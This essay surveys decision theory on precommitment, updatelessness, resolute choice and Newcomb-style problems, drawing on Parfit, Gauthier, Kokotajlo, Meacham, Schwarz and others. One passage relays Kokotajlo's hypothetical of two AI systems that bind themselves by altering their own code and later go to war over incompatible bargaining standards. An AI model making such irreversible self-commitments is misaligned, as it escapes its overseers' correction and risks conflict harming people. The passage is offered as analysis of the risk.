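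But other people can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. A normal predictor who foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors will keep going to make her think of them. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They consider a version in which Alice returns to her original plan whenever revising it would leave her open to exploitation. But she would then never swerve, which is worth −5 by her revised prior. They prefer the version that sometimes lets others exploit her.

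Macé and colleagues argue that an agent who revises in this way does not lose expected value, because she does what was best by the prior she now thinks she should have had. This defence is only as good as her method of choosing that prior, which they leave open. Under one proposal, reverse Bayesianism, an agent who thought one possibility twice as likely as another should still think so after a third occurs to her. They report the objection that becoming aware of the third may be evidence about the other two. They also leave aside uncertainty about mathematics, so the theory does not settle what to do about the digit of pi.

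### The race to commit first

If Alice had thought for longer before settling on a policy, she might have considered crazy predictors. But waiting can also be harmful, as Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem*. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken care only about the consequences of their choices. If one visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other will swerve. Each therefore wants to commit first, before she learns of a commitment by the other that would make her swerve.

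Who commits "first" depends on how much each person has learned about the other when she commits. This order can differ from the order in time, because someone who can predict another person may learn of a commitment before that person makes it. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so these agents have an incentive to do so as soon as possible.

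Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs. If neither commits, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. Let *k* be the chance that, unknown to one driver, the other has already committed.

- Committing now: −10*k*
- Waiting to find out: −*k* − 0.5 × (1 − *k*)

Committing now is better if *k* is less than about 5%. Two drivers who each think the other is unlikely to have committed will therefore both commit and crash.

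Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI, which might be able to bind itself just by altering its code. He imagines two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard rule for dividing gains. Years later they meet and go to war because each finds the other's demand unreasonable.

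He considers the objection that intelligent agents would not be so foolish. He answers that they would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each would benefit from committing before the others, so they might commit before they were wise enough to see the danger. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He says they learn by responding to news as their past selves would have wanted, so they never need to stay ignorant. Soto agrees, but replies that the past self still has to decide which news later choices should depend on. Alice can avoid a crash by making her choice depend on what the other driver does, but the other driver can exploit this. Ignoring what the other driver does would prevent anyone from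 exploiting her in this way, but she may crash. Soto sees no general rule for choosing between these risks, and expects agents with different priors to choose differently and so fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky's account therefore shows that an updateless agent can use information, but not that two of them will have compatible policies when they meet.

Proposed solutions have had limited success. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that each side could resist the other's influence by committing itself before simulating the other. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others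 have done. This works only if everyone accepts the delay, and it could start a new race to decide last.

### Whether human beings face old dilemmas

A person who today adopts the principle of acting as she would have committed to act has already lived for years without it. If someone predicted her choices during those years, she may be in the same position as the CDT agent who rewrote herself at noon, an hour after a predictor had studied her.

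*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that the choice of earlier point of view hardly matters for human beings, because nobody was predicting us closely enough before we adopted our principles. A predictor would have had to foresee both that a person would become someone who keeps commitments and whether her principle would cover forecasts made before she adopted it. If nobody could foresee whether it would, she loses nothing by making an exception for old forecasts, and gains little because the exception would apply to so few.

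This is convincing about detailed forecasts of a person's principles, but cruder forecasts can matter too. Suppose an old friend decided years ago to leave her a large sum if he thought she would one day turn down a small one. If the sums were those in Newcomb's problem, EDT would recommend turning down the small one as long as he was right slightly more than half the time. But the correlation between his forecast and her choice would have to remain once she took into account what she already knew about her own character, and it might well not. A CDT agent would take the small sum either way.

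The opposing argument works without a predictor. A large enough universe may contain many distant agents who reason much as we do. Each of us might be able to give up a little to do something the others would value, so we would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with agents we can never meet. Proponents say we are in this dilemma from birth. A CDT agent could not escape it by rewriting herself, because her successor would still defect against agents too far away for any signal to reach, just as it would against a copy made before the rewriting.

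An EDT agent does not need an earlier point of view to cooperate. With the payoffs in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, she should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than one in a thousand. In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, the post's author at first treats cooperating with distant agents as the one dilemma with origins in the past that people actually face. Another commenter persuades him that this case is no different in this respect from the dilemma with a twin. The agent's choice depends on whether she counts correlations as reasons, and she can do that today without asking what she would have committed to before she was born.

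A third commenter thinks that the choice of standpoint could still affect *what* she should do for the distant agents. Much of our reason for thinking that others share our values comes from observation. If she set aside everything she had observed, she might have no particular reason to expect her own values to be common, and so might give more weight to other values when she cooperated. The author replies that it would be inconsistent to set aside what she has learned about her own values but keep the physics that suggests the universe is large, and that without that physics she would lose her reason to believe in the distant agents at all.

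The commenter could answer that a prior might still give some probability to a large universe, and that a policy can matter a great deal if many agents share it. That would save the argument, but it relies on a prior that nobody has worked out how to choose. The dilemma also depends on how closely the distant agents' choices resemble ours. If someone cooperates because of an elaborate argument about correlation, their choice is mainly evidence about others who would follow the same argument, and there may be few of them even in a very large universe.

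## Whether a theory governs acts, policies or characters

An agent who has settled on an earlier point of view still needs a reason to act on it now. CDT gives her no such reason once the predictor has left, even though it recommends that she become a one-boxer on Sunday if she can. Critics think this refutes CDT, because a correct theory would not advise people to stop following it. Causal theorists answer that the two acts should be judged separately, since becoming a one-boxer on Sunday has excellent effects, while taking one box on Wednesday does nothing but lose her $1,000.

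Moral philosophers are used to theories like this. Utilitarians think that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. But a utilitarian may conclude that people produce more happiness by keeping their promises without calculating the consequences, partly because nobody trusts a person who breaks a promise whenever that would do some good. Few philosophers think this proves utilitarianism false. They distinguish a criterion, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. A theory is *self-effacing* if, by its own criterion, people should use some procedure other than applying that criterion.

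This answers the charge that CDT contradicts itself, but we still have to decide whether someone who made herself a one-boxer on Sunday is rational when she now turns down the $1,000.

### Making oneself irrational on purpose

Derek Parfit's account of "rational irrationality" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) implies that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it. In his example, borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber sees that no threat can move him, and so has nothing to gain by carrying one out. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence, such as inviting the robber to go ahead, is still irrational. A causal theorist can likewise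 say that it was rational for the one-boxer to acquire her disposition, but that taking only one box is still irrational.

The comparison works best for a one-boxer who has given up her freedom to choose. The drugged man cannot take advice, but a clear-headed person standing at the boxes can. If she asks whether to take the second box as well, the causal theorist has to say yes, and a good predictor will have foreseen that she would listen. So someone who remains rational by the causal theorist's standard cannot get the million just by resolving to take one box. She needs something that stops her from acting on her reasons. Causal theorists accept this as a fact about an odd situation, but the philosopher David Gauthier thought it showed that their standard was wrong.

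### From a good disposition to a good act

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating. People can often tell which kind they are dealing with, so constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss.

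Whether constraint pays depends on how well people can tell. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and her victim gets 0. Suppose that half the population is constrained. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained person mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind and is cheated. Their expected payoffs are:

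- Constrained: 1 + *p*/2 − *q*/2
- Straightforward: 1 + *q*

Constraint is therefore more advantageous if *p* is more than three times *q*. Gauthier then argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, which Parfit rejects. On Gauthier's view, the constrained maximiser is therefore rational when she passes up a chance to cheat.

Parfit's main counterexample involves two men on a desert island. One has made himself into someone who visibly carries out his threats at any cost, and he owns a bomb that would destroy the island. He forces the other man to work for him by threatening to set it off. The other man's best hope is to become someone who visibly ignores threats, and he does. Suppose the first man then threatens him anyway, by mistake. Ignoring the threat will kill them both, yet on Gauthier's principle it is rational, because it comes from the best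 disposition the second man could have had. The case closely resembles Bomb, since in both a very good gamble has turned out badly and only the fatal act remains.

Gauthier later changed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan in Parfit's case passes this test, because paying $1,000 in the city is far better than dying in the desert. The islander's refusal fails it, so he should give in. The change gets rid of the worst cases, but a person who will abandon her refusal whenever a threat arrives cannot deter a blackmailer who foresees this.

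The toxin puzzle illustrates the remaining dispute. Let the million dollars be worth 100 and the day of illness −10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, intending to drink and then not drinking 100, and never forming the intention 0. Kavka thought that a rational person could get neither 90 nor 100, because she would know that she was not going to drink and so could not intend to. Gauthier agrees that she cannot get 100 but thinks she can get 90, because once she has sincerely formed the intention, she should choose the best act compatible with it, which is to drink.

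It is hard to see why the 100 would be unavailable in the afternoon. By then the money is in her account and she can leave the vial on the table. If her intention is so strong that she can't, she has bound herself and has nothing left to decide. If she can still leave it, drinking makes her ill for a day and gains her nothing. Gauthier's test compares drinking with a life in which she never formed the intention, but she cannot return to that life by refusing to drink.

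### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a similar conclusion by appealing to plans instead of dispositions. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan that she would abandon. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without it. McClennen argues that resolve is cheaper than binding oneself. The CDT agent who paid $300,000 for a contract that kept her to one box could expect $690,000. Someone who could keep to one box by resolve alone, and whom the predictor knew to be resolute, could expect $990,000.

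The saving is a good reason to be resolute on Sunday. On Wednesday, carrying out the plan saves the resolute chooser nothing, and it is unclear how she can regard doing so as rational. Making the plan may have changed her preferences, so that she would now rather keep to it than have another $1,000. In that case, standard decision theory also recommends one-boxing, just as it recommends defiance to a blackmail victim who is proud enough. If her preferences have not changed, she is choosing the option she likes less.

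Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* starts from the difficulty that a commitment can seem redundant if the agent prefers to keep it and irrational if she does not. Andreou thinks there is room for rational resolve between the two, and her examples come from ordinary self-control. Suppose you want a comfortable retirement, which requires you to save small amounts often. On any given day you would rather spend the money and leave the saving to your future selves, since one day's contribution hardly matters. If you reason this way every day, you retire with nothing. Your selves at different times are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each would rather that all of them saved than that none did.

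You could have your bank move money into savings automatically, but people who put off saving also put off arranging this. Andreou suggests that if resolve can be rational, paying to restrict your later options may be needlessly roundabout, and useful only to people who are irrationally irresolute. Some defenders of resolve argue that it can be rational not to reopen a question. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and hold that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads you to act against your preferences.

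Andreou suspects that this contrast between acts and ways of deliberating is too simple. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. For example, a person putting $20 aside today may be saving for retirement. We can evaluate both acts and ways of deliberating either as wholes or as they unfold. She argues that the verdicts conflict only if we evaluate one as a whole and the other as it unfolds.

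In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning would let us treat Wednesday's choice as the last part of something the agent began on Sunday, which is well worth doing as a whole. But the saver has a better case for resolve than this agent, because each deposit adds a little to the pension, while leaving the $1,000 on Wednesday adds nothing to the closed box. And if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, she never began anything that could have influenced it, so the reasoning does not apply to her.

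### Excusing agents who cannot bind themselves

Another way to defend the standard theories is to blame bad results on the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made this defence in the case of Eve and the apple. Meacham generalises it into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it.

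The principle would excuse a good deal, including the man's behaviour in one of Meacham's cases, adapted from the philosopher Reed Richter. The man who has an appointment with Death is halfway between Aleppo and Damascus, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns back. He walks to and fro for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. He could have foreseen this and spent those hours in a tavern. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

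| | Who does badly without binding | Result if the agent can bind herself |
|---|---|---|
| Eve and the apple | CDT and EDT agents | She stops after a finite number of pieces |
| Halfway to Damascus | CDT agents | He walks straight to one city |
| Transparent boxes | EDT agents | She commits before she looks |
| Bets on the Yankees | EDT agents | She commits before she hears the prediction |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast before birth | CDT agents | She still takes both boxes |

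The last row is the exception, because no commitment of hers could influence a forecast made before she was born. Her poverty therefore does not result from an inability to bind herself, and the Binding Principle does not excuse it. Her inability to commit before she existed does not excuse it either, though a causal theorist might want to say so. Nobody has that ability, and a principle that excused people for lacking it would excuse almost any bad advice.

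Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He compares it with an older defence of CDT against Death in Damascus, on which the man should decide by tossing a coin. If Death cannot predict how the coin will land, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. But this changes the problem, because the man originally had no coin and almost no chance of surviving. Giving an agent the power to bind herself changes her problem in the same way, and Meacham's own rule avoids the bad results without giving her that power.

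### Who ends up rich

The Binding Principle also affects the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, to which causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Schwarz states this reply more clearly in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. The predictor offers EDT agents a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and CDT agents a choice between nothing and $1,000. The CDT agents do as well as they can with what they are offered.

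Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make the related point that for any theory, we can describe a problem that rewards agents just for following a different one. But an EDT agent will say that she was offered more because of how she chooses, and that this is why she should choose that way.

Causal theorists' second reply is that EDT agents can end up poor too, as they do with the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. If these cases count, relative wealth does not favour EDT. But if we accept the Binding Principle, they do not count, because an EDT agent who could bind herself would have avoided both results. The forecast made before birth still counts against CDT. Meacham's discussion shows that a causal theorist must therefore either accept the principle, which excuses the dithering in the desert but rules out this reply, or reject it,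 which preserves the reply but leaves the dithering unexcused.

### Paying a dollar for an empty box

Nobody loses money in Newcomb's problem. It would be worse for CDT if its followers handed over money they could have kept, and Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

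Whichever box he buys is 25% likely to contain the $3, so on average the seller makes

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

and the buyer loses the same amount. EDT recommends buying nothing. Under CDT, the buyer treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy neither box, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him, and he buys a box. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

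In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that he would buy one on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Someone who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from what the buyer would do on Tuesday.

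The seller needs very little skill at prediction, which undermines the defence that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit him. She would be right half the time just by guessing which box he will buy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer still thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least $0.05 more than its price, but he loses about $0.055 on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer who tosses a coin is harder to exploit, but CDT does not require him to toss one, and a seller who sees him take out a coin can empty both boxes.

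The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality does not fit this case well, because the buyer had a profitable option. If he buys the first box and finds it empty, the seller expected that choice and put $3 in the second box, which would have made him $2. He will usually miss this gain. A causal theorist can correctly point out that a person who buys nothing also misses it, since the seller has probably filled both boxes for her, but she does not lose any money.

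The Binding Principle doesn't help much either. If the buyer could bind himself on Monday, after the prediction was made, causal reasoning would lead him to commit to buying one of the boxes. He would value that purchase at $0.50 or more, but would lose $0.25 on average. He would commit to buying nothing only if he could do so before Sunday, and if the seller based her prediction on facts from before his birth, he could never commit in time. This is the best evidence so far that losses from old predictions are a problem for CDT itself rather than for people with weak wills.

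### Insuring a bet on Newcomb's problem

Arif Ahmed uses a counterexample, Newcomb Insurance, to try to show that CDT fails by its own standard. He takes this standard to be that you should not choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. He thinks that whatever makes this attractive also supports a rule for sequences, that you should not make a series of choices if you know that another series would leave you better off.

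The open box is now empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After you choose, but before you see inside, you must bet on the prediction. If you bet that it was accurate, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was inaccurate, you win $75 or lose $25. You are almost certain that the prediction was accurate.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
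|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you should obviously bet that the prediction was accurate. Knowing this, you may take one box if you think the predictor expected that, or both if you think he expected that instead. Either way, another row of the table pays $50 more than yours in both columns. The fourth row beats the first, and the second beats the third. Ahmed concludes that there is no reason to accept the original standard, on which the case for two-boxing rests.

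In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that CDT breaks the rule for sequences and rejects the rule. Schwarz argues that you should take both boxes because you should make the most of the situation you are in, and at any moment you control only your present choice. You should treat your later choices like those of another person. Two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither can bring that about alone. Similarly, if you have taken one box and are about to bet, it is no use knowing that you would have won $175 by taking both and betting the other way.

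This is a good answer to Ahmed. It helps that people who plan the "better" sequence, taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate", will nearly always lose $25, because the predictor will have foreseen their choice of boxes. But the answer also treats each of us as a series of separate choosers who cannot rely on one another, so we need some other explanation of why making plans is usually worthwhile.

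In a later version, Schwarz adds the option of letting a fair coin decide how many boxes to take, where the predictor cannot foresee the result. He favours a form of CDT on which an agent should choose the best of the options that she would not regret as soon as she had settled on them. Someone who makes the two choices separately can then take one box, bet "accurate" and collect $125. If she could bind herself to a whole plan at the start, the only plan she could settle on without regret would be to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". The closed box would then be as likely to be empty as full, and she could expect $75. So being able to bind oneself can reduce one's expected winnings, which is awkward for anyone who excuses every poor result by pointing to the lack of that ability.

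A commenter on the post offers a case that is harder to explain away. You pick one of three boxes, A, B and C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Let *x* be your credence that you will keep your first box. Keeping it is worth 100*x* − 100 dollars and exchanging it is worth 100*x* − 60 dollars, so under CDT you pay the $60 whatever you expect to do. You end up paying $60 for an empty box that you could have had for free. Schwarz agrees that the case is worrying, at least if the predictor can foresee how you will choose when you are undecided.

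### Whether yesterday's plan has any claim on you

Schwarz's view of the self over time is related to a more radical thesis, that every basic requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Doody (2019) discusses this thesis, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. On this view, rationality depends on how your present beliefs, desires and acts fit together, not on what you planned last week, which you may not even remember. Following yesterday's plans is therefore no more a requirement of rationality than buying the winning lottery ticket. If this is right, McClennen's resolute chooser has no special reason on Wednesday to do what she resolved on Sunday.

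Still, some sequences of choices do look irrational. If you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back, you seem foolish, even if each swap made sense to you at the time. Doody does not take sides on the thesis, but explains how such sequences could look irrational even if it is true. On a game show, you might put a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday because you expect to choose that box. If a moment later you decide you would rather ski and take the other box, without the voucher, you look irrational. But if you place the voucher by betting on a die roll with a five-in-six chance of going your way, and you lose, you merely look unlucky. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. You could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday, but you could not have hidden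 the bad roll.

On this account, a person who cannot bear to betray her past self has a present desire to be someone who stays loyal, and that desire counts only as much as she cares about being loyal.

The single-time view threatens theories that give authority to plans an agent actually made. It does not by itself rule out every theory that looks back. Meacham describes a variant of his rule that depends only on what the agent believes and wants at present:

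CoEU\*(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(*w* : CS) · u(*w*)

Here cr and u are her current credences and utilities, and each icᵢ is a set of initial credences that she thinks she might have had. She works out how good each strategy CS would be by each icᵢ, and weights the results by how likely she now thinks it is that icᵢ was hers. The rule requires only what she can consult today, so anyone who objects to it has to object to what it recommends.

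### What the date marks

If an agent who follows CDT rewrites herself at noon to follow its successor, she will take one box from a predictor who studied her after the rewrite, but both boxes from one who studied her before it. By late afternoon she can no longer affect what either predictor has done, and her choice is equally good evidence about both. It is unclear what could justify treating them differently.

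The line was not arbitrary from her position at noon, because she had a causal reason for each part of the rule. One part would bring her a million dollars and the other would save her $1,000. The rule can still look strange in use. Suppose a woman adopts it on her twentieth birthday and years later faces an old schoolfriend in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They think alike, partly because they had the same teachers and partly because they spent the summer after that birthday arguing with each other. When she decides whether to cooperate, she will count the likeness only to the extent that her new rule helped to shape his thinking that summer. Critics say that no sensible theory would divide up a single resemblance like this, and that the division is left over from starting with CDT. A causal theorist can reply that the summer's arguments are the only source of the resemblance she could influence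 by changing her rule.

However, her having once been able to affect something is a reason for acting now only if past commitments have some authority. Gauthier's later test gives them that authority, and it makes much the same distinction. Her noon commitment got her a million from the one o'clock predictor, so she is better off for having made it even after she leaves the $1,000. It got her nothing from the eleven o'clock predictor, whose box was already full or empty. Someone who accepts the test can say that the date separates commitments that have brought a benefit from those that could not, much as a person is bound only by promises she has made.

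Someone who thinks that only present effects matter will reject the split. On this view, the agent should take both boxes from both predictors by late afternoon, and if she takes only one from the later predictor, she is being irrational in the useful way Parfit described. On an updateless theory such as FDT, she should take one box from each, because that would have been the best policy, whether or not she adopted it in time.

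The split position therefore describes well what a CDT agent would build, and it is a defensible account of what someone owes to commitments she has made. It is much less convincing as a general theory of rational choice. It requires two people with the same beliefs, desires and options to treat the same predictor differently because one of them changed her rule an hour earlier, and only someone who already accepted CDT would have a reason to make the choice depend on that.

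### Two ways to keep the word "rational"

William MacAskill's *global CDT* applies causal evaluation to personalities, dispositions and rules as well as to acts, as *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* explains. In Newcomb's problem, the best act is to take both boxes, but the best disposition to have had when the prediction was made is a disposition to take one. These verdicts are consistent because one is about the act and the other is about the disposition. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, however, global CDT does not favor even the disposition to one-box, because neither her disposition nor her act influences the prediction.

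The post objects that global CDT splits up what should be a single idea, that you should act as you would have committed yourself to act. It also argues that the theory fails in a counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, she knows that heads was never going to happen, so she counts no benefit from heads even when she evaluates her whole character.

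The post itself proposes that the standard theories keep the word "rational" and that FDT's distinctive advice get a new name. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should make our future selves act irrationally. Commitment theory starts from the "great commitment", a resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. This is supposed to lead to the same acts as FDT, without requiring anyone to believe that a person who takes the box with the bomb in it is choosing rationally. The proposal is close to Parfit's position, except that loyalty to one's past self replaces the drug.

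The post describes the great commitment as tautologically good, but that is too quick. It is trivially good to commit now to whatever it is good to commit to *now*, but it does not follow that you should now commit to what it *would have been* good to commit to earlier. For a CDT agent, the two commitments differ whenever a predictor has already studied her, because the wider one costs her $1,000 more for each old forecast. Extending the great commitment to old dilemmas therefore requires a separate argument.

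Wei Dai objects in the comments to the post's concession that we should force our future selves to be irrational. He thinks getting the meaning of "rational" right matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept, and nobody has ruled out a more elegant account on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. He also worries that the new vocabulary would persuade people now but cause confusion later. The post's author replies that discussing smaller claims before the deepest disagreements can help, and that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. However, he does not think the new framing works in the end, because he doubts that anyone can justify acts like taking the bomb without making claims about what is real.

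Dai's objection also has practical force. Someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box is told that taking both boxes is rational but that her commitment requires her to take only one. She needs to know which to do. If she should always keep the commitment, calling the other choice "rational" gives her no guidance. If she should sometimes break it, commitment theory and FDT sometimes recommend different acts.
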